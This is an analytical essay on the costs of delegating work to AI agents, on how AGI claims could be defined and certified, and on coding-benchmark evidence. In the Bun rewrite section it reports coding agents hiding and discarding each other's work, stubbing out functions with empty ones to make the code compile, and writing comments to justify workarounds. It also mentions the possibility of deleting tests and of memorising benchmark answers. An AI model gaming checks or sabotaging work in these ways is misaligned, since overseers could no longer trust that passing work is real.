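Let *a* be the cost of running the agent and *v* the cost of reviewing its work. The school pays both every time. With probability *p* the work is good and there is nothing more to pay. With probability 1 − *p* it is bad, and one of two things happens. The officer may catch the failure and do the job herself, at cost *h*. Or she may miss it, which happens for a share *m* of failures, and the school suffers a loss *L*. The expected cost is therefore

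*C* = *a* + *v* + (1 − *p*)[(1 − *m*)*h* + *mL*]

Delegating pays if *C* is less than *h*, the cost of having the officer do the job from the start.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent costs £20, review costs £100 and the officer's day costs £400. She misses 10% of failures, and each missed failure costs £5,000 because the school has to rerun exams. The expected cost is then £120 + £860 × (1 − *p*), which is below £400 only if *p* is above about 0.67.

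The cost of delegating depends heavily on which success rate the school uses. If it counts every timetable without clashes as a success, *p* is 80% and delegating costs £292 on average, a clear saving. But only 55% of all timetables meet the officer's standard, and at that rate the average cost is £507. If the flaws she objects to would do real damage, the school loses money by relying on the higher rate.

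Changing one part of the example at a time gives these break-even rates:

| Change | Success rate above which delegating pays |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| The agent is free | 65% |
| Review costs £300 | 91% |
| Review misses 1% of failures | 37% |
| Review misses 30% of failures | 84% |
| Nobody reviews the work | 92% |

Better or cheaper checking helps a lot, while making the agent free hardly helps. This fits what Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, that the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of verifying it. They point out that people first adopted AI widely for chat, images and short pieces of code, which a person can check in seconds. They expect verification to become the scarce resource as agents take on longer, higher-stakes work.

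The stakes determine whether review is worthwhile. If a missed failure cost the school £500 instead of £5,000, skipping the review would be cheaper at any success rate. A parent who asks an agent for a revision plan can just try the plan. When the potential loss is large, work that looks finished still needs review. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that apparently complete work at OpenAI can contain mistakes that take considerable effort to correct.

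Suppose the school has a second model do the review instead of the officer, and this costs £5 but misses 30% of failures. Delegating would then pay only if the agent succeeded more than 79% of the time, so the school would need a better agent than it did with the officer checking. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI reviewers tend to share the blind spots of the systems they check, which creates false confidence. A second model could still help if it made different mistakes from the agent, or if it ran a definite test such as counting clashes.

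If each attempt has the same independent chance of success, letting the agent retry after the officer catches a failure doesn't change the break-even rate. At that rate, another attempt costs as much on average as the officer does. At higher success rates, retrying saves money, but less than the formula gives if the agent keeps failing the same tasks, as GPT-5 often did.

The formula also assumes that a failed timetable is worthless. If the officer can fix it in ten minutes, delegating may be worthwhile at a much lower success rate.

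METR has tried to compare real costs by measuring an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget, the agent achieves more for the same money. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public project in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1% gain in speed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. Only GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 reached meaningful expenditure horizons, with real gains of about 1% and 1.5%. The highest horizon was $3,300. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and the trial covers one unusual project and older models, so we can't use it to compare agents with people in general.

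Agents that work all day can also be expensive. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October. That would pay for two days of human work at the $150 an hour that METR assumed for people in its trial. The agents may still be worth the money, since they may do more than two days' work. In a survey, the median researcher said they would trade 40% of their team's headcount to keep these agents for three months.

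### Human mistakes

The formula assumes the officer's timetables are perfect, but people make mistakes too. If 2% of her timetables contain an error that costs £5,000, having her do the job costs £500 on average, and the agent's break-even rate falls from 67% to 60%. If 5% contain such an error, it falls to 51%. Time horizons also leave out how often people fail, because METR times only their successful attempts. Some of the professionals may have failed the same tasks as the agent.

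One reply is that we understand human mistakes better. A colleague who has worked with the officer for years may know that she gets careless late on Fridays and sometimes forgets subjects with few candidates, and so knows where to look. An agent might produce an otherwise good timetable but leave out a pupil for no obvious reason. *Defining AI Agents* cites a study in which some users misunderstood when they needed to take over from an agent. In the formula, unfamiliar mistakes make *m* larger, and raising *m* from 10% to 30% increased the break-even rate to 84%.

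This disadvantage may shrink as the school gains experience, though a new model could make different mistakes. Catalini and colleagues also worry that automating routine work removes the practice people need to become expert enough to check it. The exams officer can review timetables because she has made dozens. If the agent makes them all from now on, her successor may miss more mistakes.

The other reply is that a person can be held accountable for mistakes. If the officer makes one, she has to explain it to the head teacher and may lose her job, so she has a reason to check twice. If the agent makes one, the school has to pay for it unless the supplier has agreed to.

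But suppliers can agree to cover these losses, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell guarantees of outcomes as well as the work itself. At the original break-even rate, missed failures cost the school about £160 per timetable on average, so a supplier that covered them would have to charge at least that much extra. The school could use the guarantee's price to help estimate how often the supplier expected the agent to fail, though the guarantee wouldn't make the agent more accurate. The school would have good reason to doubt a 99% success rate advertised by a supplier that refused to cover any losses.

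## What a narrow functional definition must specify

Anyone who claims that agents are AGI in one domain must specify which tasks count, who judges the results and how much help the agent gets, along with several other things. Without those first three details, customers can learn little even from a supplier's advertised 99% success rate. The definition behind the claim would read roughly as follows, where each phrase in italics is a blank to fill in.

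An agent, meaning *a particular model and harness*, is general within a domain if it completes *a share* of *a fixed population of tasks*, including *some unfamiliar ones*, to *a standard of quality*. It must succeed as often as *a group of people* do on *tasks of a given length*, with *limited supervision*, at *a limited cost* and within *limits on its authority*. *Someone* must also certify the result. A narrow functional definition must specify each italicized term.

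Each blank closes a loophole:

1. Task population. The tasks, or the rule for drawing them, have to exist before the test. Otherwise the claimant can leave out whatever the agent fails.
2. Share. "Most tasks" means nothing without a way of counting them.
3. Comparison class. An agent can beat the average adult at programming and still be useless as a programmer, because the average adult can't program.
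4. Quality. Code that runs may still be such a mess that the next programmer has to rewrite it.
5. Success rate and task length. An agent that nearly always finishes ten-minute jobs may fail half of the day-long ones.
6. Unfamiliar tasks. Without them, a large enough collection of ready-made answers could pass.
7. Supervision. If an expert corrects every mistake, even a poor agent will finish most jobs.
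8. The system. Three products that each do a third of the work don't add up to one general agent.
9. Cost and time. An agent that spends a month and $50,000 on a morning's work has the ability but won't replace anybody.
10. Authority. The quickest way to fix a payroll error might be to copy everyone's bank details. An employer would dismiss a person who did that, so the agent's success shouldn't count either. But an agent without the passwords that employees use every day may fail for that reason alone.
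11. Certifier. Somebody has to apply the other ten, preferably somebody with nothing to gain.

People who care only about ability can specify "any cost", but they should still state it, because a reader considering buying the agent will otherwise assume a limit.

### What "most tasks" can mean

A bus company employs one programmer to maintain the software that sells tickets and assigns drivers. Her 40-hour week contains ten kinds of work, and an agent can do the first seven. The numbers are invented. The "value" of each kind of work is what the company would lose if nobody did it for a week.

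| Kind of work | Jobs | Hours | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing small bugs | 9 | 3 | £600 |
| Writing tests | 6 | 2 | £200 |
| Updating outside software | 4 | 2 | £900 |
| Answering staff questions | 12 | 2 | £100 |
| Writing instructions | 2 | 1 | £50 |
| Producing reports | 4 | 2 | £250 |
| Checking a contractor's code | 8 | 2 | £300 |
| **The agent's seven kinds** | **45** | **14** | **£2,400** |
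| Tracing faults that nobody can reproduce | 1 | 8 | £1,400 |
| Agreeing new features with depot managers | 2 | 6 | £400 |
| Building new features | 2 | 12 | £800 |
| **All ten kinds** | **50** | **40** | **£5,000** |

The agent can do 70% of the types of task in the worker's job and 90% of the individual tasks, but those tasks take up only 35% of her hours and produce 48% of the value. It does "most" of her work by the first two measures and less than half by the other two. The company would still need someone for the other 26 hours a week.

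Value is the hardest column to fill in, because one kind of work often depends on another. Meeting the depot managers seems to be worth £400, but skipping the meetings might make the new features useless and lose the company another £800. Hours are a better measure for a claim about doing a person's job, provided they are the hours people needed without an agent.

Executives rarely say how they measure the share of work that AI can do. R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* quotes Brockman saying that new models went from doing "like 20% of your tasks to like 80%". For a programmer who does 50 tasks in a 40-hour week, 80% could mean 40 small tasks that take her about 12 hours, or it could mean tasks that take her 32 hours.

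The choice between tasks and whole occupations also seems to affect forecasts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* cites a survey of AI researchers in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than workers, and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

### Judging the definitions themselves

That paper, by the business researcher J. E. Aguilera Briones, offers a way to compare definitions of AGI. It asks whether a definition is fit to settle a public dispute, and rates it high, partial or low on five criteria:

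- Testability: could independent evaluators apply it and agree on the result?
- Generality: does it require breadth across different domains, fixed in advance, or success in conditions the system wasn't prepared for?
- Autonomy: does it say whether the system has to act on its own? A definition that openly accepts prompted answers rates as high as one that demands independence. Only silence rates low.
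- Comparison standard: does it say exactly whom or what the system must match?
- Stability: do results keep their meaning over time, with no changes to the rules after the results are in?

A separate, unscored audit records who wrote the definition, who gains from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules.

Aguilera Briones then tests a typical claim against five families of definition. The claim is that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It passes only under a performance definition, which counts results on tasks, and only if everyone accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. An economic definition can't settle it without evidence that AI is replacing labour. The systems rate as "Emerging" on Google DeepMind's levels, fall short of an educated adult on the ten-ability test,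 and do poorly on the new puzzles used in Chollet's approach.

The verdict under Chollet's approach relies on outdated evidence from a 2025 competition, in which the best entry scored 24% on an earlier set of puzzles, long before Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3. One person chose the definitions, wrote the scoring rules and gave the scores, and nobody has tested whether other evaluators would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls the exercise a demonstration.

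The performance definition was rated low on every criterion except testability, where it was rated partial. But Aguilera Briones assembled it from common phrases, and it does not specify the tasks, the people or the level of autonomy. A performance definition that specified all three should do much better, though one limited to a single domain would still rate low for generality.

### Three attempts at fixed criteria

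In August 2025, Forrester, a technology advisory firm, defined AGI as software that autonomously pursues goals across domains by learning new skills, collaborating and building tools. It expected the first of four stages, "competent AGI", to arrive between 2026 and 2030. At that stage, a system would work effectively in a specific domain under close supervision and carry out related tasks over days. It would also identify gaps in its own knowledge and improve through memory and self-criticism.

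In September 2026, Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* said that Astra had reached this stage. Forrester gave Astra credit for building tools because it wrote its own programs while playing ARC-AGI-3. Astra "just barely" passed on learning, because it needed OpenAI's harness to learn and lost what it had learned when the run ended. Forrester rated collaboration the weakest of the three, since models can clarify a goal in conversation but do so unreliably.

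Forrester followed good practice by writing its criteria down 13 months early, but it names no domain, tasks, comparison class, success rate or cost. It also certified the result itself while selling advice on how to prepare for AGI. Its main evidence is a set of games, which can't show that Astra carries out related tasks over days. The first stage, "competent AGI", requires one domain under close supervision, while the definition requires autonomy across domains, so a system can reach that stage without being AGI by Forrester's own definition.

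In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage specified more of the details. On 30 December 2024 they bet on whether AI would be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus will give $2,000 to charity, and if it can't, Brundage will give $20,000. Developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree, but they may not enter ten separate systems. The suggested budget is $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of effort per task. A panel that both men accept will decide the outcome.

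The threshold of eight tasks out of ten is harder to reach than it looks. By their own description, four of the tasks are what one might expect of ordinary adults, such as following the plot of a new film. Two need an expert, and four would stretch the most proficient people. An AI that managed all the tasks in the first two groups would score six and fall short. To reach eight, it would also have to do two of the four hardest tasks, which are writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, making Nobel-calibre discoveries, and converting mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check.

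The bet's main gap is that it doesn't always specify how often the AI must succeed. For proofs, it must succeed on 20 papers out of 20, but for code it must only "reliably" write more than 10,000 lines without a bug. Three tasks allow little or no human involvement, and the acceptable amount is unspecified for the others. The bet also sets no limits on authority, and the comparison class changes from task to task.

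Far more money depended on the AGI clause in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. Their 2019 contract, which became public as an exhibit in Musk's court case against Altman, defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", according to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). This is almost exactly the Charter's wording, so it also doesn't specify which tasks count, what share of them is enough, or which humans the system must outperform. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI alone could decide when it had met the definition.

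The later profit threshold of about $100 billion was easy to measure but unlikely to be met for years. OpenAI was losing money and didn't expect an annual profit until 2029, according to The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns*. In October, OpenAI (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI. OpenAI would stop sharing revenue with Microsoft once the panel verified AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare early and Microsoft a reason to object. The announcement specified who would certify AGI, but it didn't name the panel's members or give criteria for them to apply.

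Six months later, the payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI had reached AGI. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that they would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and mentioned neither AGI nor the panel. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* interprets the phrase as an apparent reference to the AGI clause. At Astra's launch in September, Brockman could welcome reporters to "the AGI era" without a panel having to meet. He confirmed that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026).

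The companies didn't explain why they changed the terms, so the episode doesn't prove that they found the definition unworkable. Aguilera Briones concludes only that the arrangements for deciding on AGI were unstable. The companies could renegotiate those arrangements, but a government that wrote the same definition into law could not change it as easily.

### A definition for one domain

The bus company's programmer belongs to a domain one could call programming for small companies. Here is one way to fill in the blanks for it:

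| Blank | Filled in |
|---|---|
| Task population | 300 jobs drawn at random from those that 60 small companies give their programmers in the three months after the evaluator publishes the rules |
| Share | At least as large a share of the work, weighted by human hours, as the fifteenth-best of 20 professionals completes; and in each kind of work, at least half the share that the median professional completes |
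| Comparison class | Programmers with two years' experience of such work who are new to the company |
| Quality | A reviewer who doesn't know who did the job would accept it without major changes |
| Success rate and length | One attempt per job; the half-share minimum also applies to jobs that take people more than a day |
| Unfamiliar tasks | At least 30 jobs that depend on private code or new rules and have no close precedent; the half-share minimum applies here too |
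| Supervision | Answers to factual questions, such as a new colleague would get, but no corrections |
| System | One agent sold for programming in general, unchanged throughout |
| Cost and time | No more than the professionals' average for the same jobs, including review |
| Authority | A new employee's permissions; a job fails if the agent exceeds them |
| Certifier | An organisation with no stake in the verdict, which publishes the result of every job |

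The test would be expensive but feasible. If the jobs take 48 minutes on average, like those at the bus company, 20 professionals would need a total of 4,800 hours to do them all. At $150 an hour, the rate METR assumed in its cost trial, their time would cost $720,000. This is less than the computing budget for a single task in the Marcus–Brundage bet.

A competent professional should pass, and most would, because 15 of the 20 professionals reach the main threshold. A few might fall below one of the minimums or work too slowly. Requiring the agent to match the median professional in each of ten kinds of work would set the bar too high. Half of all professionals would fail on any one kind, and if their skills were unrelated, only about one in 1,000 would pass on all ten. Skills tend to go together, so more would pass than that, but probably still a minority. The bet's coding task also sets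 the bar too high, since very few working programmers reliably write 10,000 lines without a bug.

A fixed script should not meet the definition. Someone could write scripts that update the bus company's outside software, produce its usual reports and send stock answers to staff questions. If they always worked, they would do 20 of the 50 weekly jobs. But those jobs take only six of the 40 hours, and the scripts would score nothing on the other seven kinds of work.

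A much larger collection of scripts, built over ten years, might cover nearly every recurring job, and it could then meet the main threshold and most of the minimums. It would still fail the 30 unfamiliar jobs, because nobody had written scripts for them. Without that row of the table, the collection might pass. An agent may write its own scripts as part of a job, but the collection's owner couldn't add any during the test, because the system has to stay unchanged.

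The row on unfamiliar tasks is also the hardest to enforce. Outside evaluators don't know everything a model saw in training, so they can only choose tasks that are unlikely to resemble its training data. Applying a fare rule that a town council invented last week is a fairly safe choice.

The exact numbers are open to argument. A hospital might want the agent to match the best of the 20 professionals, and a start-up might accept one that matches the worst, but both need to choose before they see the results.

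### Moving the goalposts

Forrester accuses independent critics of shifting the standard for AGI towards superintelligence, citing Marcus as its example. He helped write the definition based on a well-educated adult, but when Huang declared that AGI had arrived, he answered with the much harder list from his bet. A reader had similarly complained under the original post that Pulitzer, Oscar and Nobel standards went substantially beyond AGI.

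Marcus put his name to the bet in 2024 and the definition in 2025, both well before Astra existed, which partly clears him of changing his criteria in response to it. His longer record is mixed. Marcus (2022) offered a $100,000 bet over Elon Musk's predictions in which three of five achievements would have been enough, while the bet with Brundage requires eight of ten. But the later list leaves out physical tasks from his earlier proposals, such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, which would have been hard for any AI without a good robot.

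A better criticism is that Marcus used the list to show a lack of generality, which it can't do. He and Brundage agreed that completing eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, but not that a lower score would show its absence.

The opposite charge is that those who announce AGI have lowered the standard for it. In March, Huang's example was an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars, and by September he had no test. Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era* traces OpenAI's standard from the Charter's economic work, to the profit threshold, to Brockman's statement that "for me personally" AGI is here. It acknowledges that the Charter's wording hasn't changed, but points out that OpenAI's launch materials didn't show how Astra meets that wording and left out GDPval, the company's own test of economically valuable tasks. The charge could also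 apply to Forrester, because its first stage requires less than its definition of AGI.

Changing a standard is sometimes legitimate. If test questions have leaked into training data, for example, evaluators should replace them, even though scores will probably fall. Aguilera Briones's stability criterion suggests that anyone who changes a standard should announce the change, apply it only to later results, and let the old verdict stand under the old rules. A critic who wants a harder test should first concede that the system passed the easier one. If an executive proposes an easier test, they should say which requirement it drops.

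By this rule, the charge of lowering the standard is the stronger of the two in 2026. Marcus chose the harder of two standards, but both were public and dated, so anyone can check Astra against them, which isn't possible with Brockman's personal feeling or Huang's three words.

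## The evidence from coding

Sequoia Capital calls coding agents the first example of AGI, and no other domain offers a stronger case. But writing code is only part of a programmer's job. Suppose the bus company's depot managers want drivers to be able to swap shifts on their phones. The programmer has to find out whether a manager must approve each swap and what happens if a swap leaves a driver with too little rest (requirements). She decides where the program will record swaps and which other parts of it will use that information (design). Then she writes and tests the code, and the company's contractor checks it for mistakes (review). Once the feature is live, she has to notice that it becomes very slow on Sunday evenings, when everyone checks the week's rota (operation). Two years later the rules on rest change, and whoever has her job then must find and change the relevant code (maintenance).

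Most of the evidence on coding agents concerns the middle of this list. A typical benchmark gives the agent existing code and a written request, so somebody has already decided what the program should do. Newer benchmarks also check whether a reviewer would accept the result. Design gets less attention. Snorkel AI lists one design test, LibraryDesignBench, which measures how well agents design libraries (code for other programs to use) that other agents can use. Claude Opus 5.5 leads it with 48.9%. None of the tests below has an agent look after a live service for months.

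### What faulty tests do to a score

The best-known coding benchmark, SWE-bench, contains 2,294 real problems from 12 open-source projects. Three of those projects supply nearly two thirds of the problems, according to the counts in Willison's *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (2026). The agent receives the code as it was before developers fixed a bug, along with a description of the bug, and tries to fix it. A program then grades the fix by running tests.

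SWE-bench Verified is a selection of 500 of these problems that people checked for quality. In February 2026, OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems.

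Together, these two faults can inflate scores. Suppose a user complains that the message for an expired bus ticket is confusing. The original programmer changed it to "Ticket expired", and the test requires exactly those words. A programmer who writes "This ticket has expired" fails, while a model trained on the original repair may pass because it memorized the wording. At least 82 of the 500 problems had tests that could reject a correct answer, so scores close to 100% may partly reflect memorization.

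OpenAI later gave up on the successor, SWE-bench Pro, too, and neither test appears among Astra's launch results. Datacurve, which makes a rival benchmark, audited Pro's graders and found 8% false positives (wrong solutions that pass) and 25% false negatives (correct solutions that fail). If this means that 8% of all wrong solutions pass and 25% of all correct ones fail, an agent that really solves a share *q* of the problems will score

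0.75*q* + 0.08(1 − *q*)

which gives these results:

| Problems the agent really solves | Its score |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8% |
| 24% | 24% |
| 60% | 48% |
| 90% | 68% |
| 100% | 75% |

The faults raise the scores of weak agents and lower those of strong ones. An agent that scores 10% may solve only 3% of the problems, while one that scores 70% may solve more than 90%. The faults also shrink the differences between agents by a third, so a real gap of ten points appears as less than seven.

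A project may not want a repair even if it is correct. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which maintainers review before merging it into the main code. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests and would not have merged many that passed the automatic tests. The decisions were hypothetical, and the maintainers could request changes instead of accepting. Human programmers often need a second attempt too, so a request for changes is less damning than a failed test. But a company that counts every passed test as finished work will underestimate how much review remains.

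### The current benchmarks

FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which also makes the coding agent Devin, tries to measure whether a maintainer would merge an agent's work. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) report in *Introducing FrontierCode* that more than 20 maintainers wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each.

For every task, the maintainer lists criteria and marks as blockers those that a solution must meet to be merged. A solution that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, it earns points for the criteria it meets. Ordinary tests check that the program works and that nothing else has broken. The grader also runs the agent's own tests on the old, faulty code, where they should fail, because a test that passes there hasn't detected the fault. Other checks limit which files the agent may change and by how much, and a language model judges style and readability.

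One task requires a single function that prints all of a program's warnings. Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line of a long warning and printed the other lines the old way. Users would see the same text either way. But if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would get there, so this counts as a blocker in the task. The next programmer to work on the code would probably agree with the maintainer about that, though it may seem fussy to someone who judges only by the current output.

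In June 2026, Opus 4.8 had the best score on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3%. By September, several models scored about 53% on a revised version. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that the revised version gives zero to any run in which the agent used the internet unfairly, such as by looking up the solution. Only attempts that clear every blocker earn points, and none can earn more than 100%, so an average of 53% means that at least 53% of attempts cleared every blocker. That is a good result on tasks chosen for their difficulty, but up to 47% of attempts weren't fit to merge.

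Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, tests larger tasks, with reference solutions that average 668 lines, compared with 120 in SWE-bench Pro. It has 113 tasks from 91 projects in five programming languages, according to Epoch AI. Datacurve wrote the tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the projects, so models are less likely to have seen them. The grader checks only what the finished code does.

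Terminal-Bench covers a wider range of tasks. The agent works through a command line, typing instructions to the computer. The version in the peer-reviewed paper *Terminal-Bench* (2026) had 89 tasks. Version 3.0 had 74 harder ones in seven domains. Its required outputs include database copies, chip designs and music scores, so a high score is evidence about more than coding. For version 4.0, Terminal-Bench's developers removed eight tasks, repaired 19 and gave agents eight hours for each task. Grants from OpenAI, Anthropic and others support the leaderboard runs.

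These are some of the scores OpenAI published with Astra. Claude Opus 5.5, which came out later in September, scored 66.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% | 19.1% |
| FrontierCode 1.1, 100 hardest tasks | 53.3% | 47.5% | 50.9% | 43.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | 72.7% | 67.4% | 73.8% |
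| OpenAI's database migrations | 63.9% | 42.7% | 57.8% | |

Astra and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash score almost the same on DeepSWE, but Astra's score on Terminal-Bench is three times Gemini's. Even within software work, ability varies enough that no single benchmark can measure it across the whole domain.

Small changes to a test also matter. On version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 nearly tied, at 34.4% and 33.8%, according to Terminal-Bench. In OpenAI's results for version 4.0, Fable 5 led by seven points, with 44.5% to Sol's 37.3%. Different settings may explain part of this change, but so may the longer time limit and the repaired tasks. On FrontierCode, OpenAI gave Astra an extra instruction to avoid unrelated changes and write clean, mergeable code. Codex contains a similar instruction, so this is fair by the rule for harnesses, but it could account for some of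 Astra's lead over Sol.

A database migration moves an organisation's records to a new system or structure, ideally without losing any or breaking the programs that use them. Companies pay for this maintenance work, and Astra scored 63.9% on it, well above Sol's 42.7%. But the test is internal to OpenAI, which sells the top-scoring model, and outsiders can't repeat it.

These percentages don't measure the share of programming that agents can do. Terminal-Bench's developers remove a task once every kind of model in the latest generation solves it five times out of five. This keeps the benchmark useful for ranking models, but it also lowers their scores without any change in their abilities. An agent that scores 58% on Terminal-Bench may handle nearly all the small bugs at the bus company, but we can't tell from the score whether it does.

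Averages also hide how much an agent's results vary between attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* gives agents up to 20 hours per task and runs each task five times. Its website reports the best and worst results as well as the average. The worst result is useful to an employer, who will usually pay for one attempt and have to accept the result.

### How one engineer and 64 agents rewrote Bun

In May 2026, Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, his program for running and packaging JavaScript software, in the language Rust. The job was far bigger than any in these benchmarks. Bun had 535,496 lines of code in Zig, a language that leaves programmers to free memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept making Bun crash or leak memory. Rust catches many such mistakes before a program runs. People download Bun more than 22 million times a month, and Claude Code depends on it. Sumner had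 early access to Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes first spending about three hours with Claude working out how to translate Zig patterns into Rust. Claude wrote up the results as a guide, and Sumner tested the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. He ran about 50 workflows, which are loops that give agents fixed roles. Typically, one agent wrote the code, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. Up to 64 agents worked at once.

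The first full translation didn't run. The compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, and the agents worked through the list. Then they ran Bun's existing tests and fixed whatever failed. Eleven days after the start, every test passed on all six versions of Bun for different computers, and Sumner merged the new code.

For most of the 11 days, Sumner read the agents' output and changed the loops when something went wrong. Two minutes into the main run, agents that shared a copy of the code began hiding and discarding one another's work, so he banned the commands responsible. Later, when told to get the code to compile, they replaced troublesome functions with empty ones. They also wrote long comments to justify their workarounds, so he told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Correcting the loops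 instead of the code let him supervise much more work, but the agents still had an expert supervising them.

The port could be checked because the new Bun had to do what the old one did, so nobody needed to decide what users wanted. Agents and people could compare each new file with the one it replaced. Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, which Bun runs, so they worked on the Rust version without translation. They made over a million checks on each computer system. An agent could have cheated by deleting or skipping tests, but Sumner checked that all the tests had run.

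Few programming jobs come with so much help. The shift-swapping feature has no old version to compare with, and whoever writes its tests must first learn what the depot managers mean by a fair swap. In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely lists three conditions for repeating Sumner's success: a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust set of tests, and a willingness to spend heavily without knowing how well it will work. He also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who finds Fable best at hard, focused tasks "with clear reward functions". This evidence supports the master-skill argument, but only for work that a computer can check.

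Sumner reports 19 known regressions, or faults introduced by the rewrite, that the million checks missed. All have since been repaired. In one, an agent left a temporary number in place of the real one, which cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. Real projects exceeded the new limit, but the tests never had. In another, a necessary step ended up inside a check that Rust leaves out of finished programs, so the feature worked for the developers but broke for some users.

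These losses are modest for a change of this size. The new version also fixed 128 bugs, and Claude Code has run on it since June. Willison (2026) passed on a short command that lets users confirm that Claude Code uses the new version. This check is helpful because Anthropic owns Bun and sells the model that rewrote it.

The agents' work before the merge would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to do the port. At METR's rate of $150 an hour and 2,000 hours each, that comes to $900,000, more than five times as much as the agents, not counting Sumner's own time. But Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the bugs one at a time, so the agents made it worthwhile to do a job that no one would otherwise have done.

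### Code written at work

The port added just over a million lines to Bun and gave its users much the same program with fewer crashes. Counting lines would therefore greatly exaggerate how much new software they got, yet companies often describe their use of AI by counting lines. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The Bun port also took place in May and may have raised that figure if Anthropic counted it.

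The share of code that AI writes doesn't measure the share of work it does, either. Suppose a team used to write 100 lines a day by hand. If agents now add 400 lines a day and the people write as much as before, AI writes 80% of the code but nobody's workload has fallen. If the team still produces 100 lines a day and agents write 80 of them, AI's share is the same, but the people's jobs have changed a great deal. Anthropic's figure does show that its programmers now accept a lot of code from Claude, which they'd be unlikely to do if most of it were useless.

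Pull request counts come a little closer to measuring finished work. He et al. reported in July 2026 that pull requests among 802 developers had reached 2.09 times the baseline. But a pull request is only a proposed change, and an agent can raise the count by splitting one large change into five small ones without achieving more.

In the most useful study, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but raised releases, the finished versions that developers publish, by only 30%. According to MIT Sloan's account of their work, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), downloads did not rise to match.

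Much of this gap is to be expected when only one stage of a job speeds up. Suppose that writing code takes 36% of the time needed to produce a release, and the rest is spent deciding what to build, reviewing the code and deploying it. If agents make the writing 2.8 times as fast (a 180% increase), a release that took 100 days takes about 77, so the team can publish 30% more releases a year. Even instant coding would raise the team's output by only 56% if the other work took as long as before. I inferred the 36% from two headline figures, so it isn't evidence about any real team.

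The other work may also grow. Someone has to read the extra pull requests, and the number of experienced reviewers hasn't doubled. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues (2026) studied 33,000 pull requests submitted by agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Common reasons for failure included reviewers abandoning the requests, agents duplicating other submissions, and code breaking the project's automatic build. Better programming wouldn't necessarily solve the first two problems, because the agent would have to know what colleagues were already doing and which changes reviewers had time for.

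Releases can understate the benefits, though. The bus company's programmer might use an agent to write a small tool that checks the rota each night, and she would never publish it. A release that fixes 128 bugs counts the same as one that fixes two. People may also spend the time agents save them on something other than making more software. The 30% is better evidence of finished work than the 180%, but neither measures the work's value.

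### Which blanks the evidence fills

Set against the narrow definition for one domain, the coding evidence looks like this:

| Blank | What the evidence supplies |
|---|---|
| Task population | Fixed lists of tasks, mostly from open-source projects and often chosen for difficulty; no random sample of employers' work |
| Share | Scores on those lists, but no share of working hours |
| Comparison class | Maintainers' standards on FrontierCode; no human programmers' scores in OpenAI's results |
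| Quality | FrontierCode's blockers, and METR's review by maintainers |
| Success rate and length | Repeated attempts on several benchmarks, and METR's time horizons |
| Unfamiliar tasks | DeepSWE's original tasks, though in public projects |
| Supervision | None during benchmark runs; frequent steering for Bun |
| System | Named models, but with harnesses and instructions that vary between tests |
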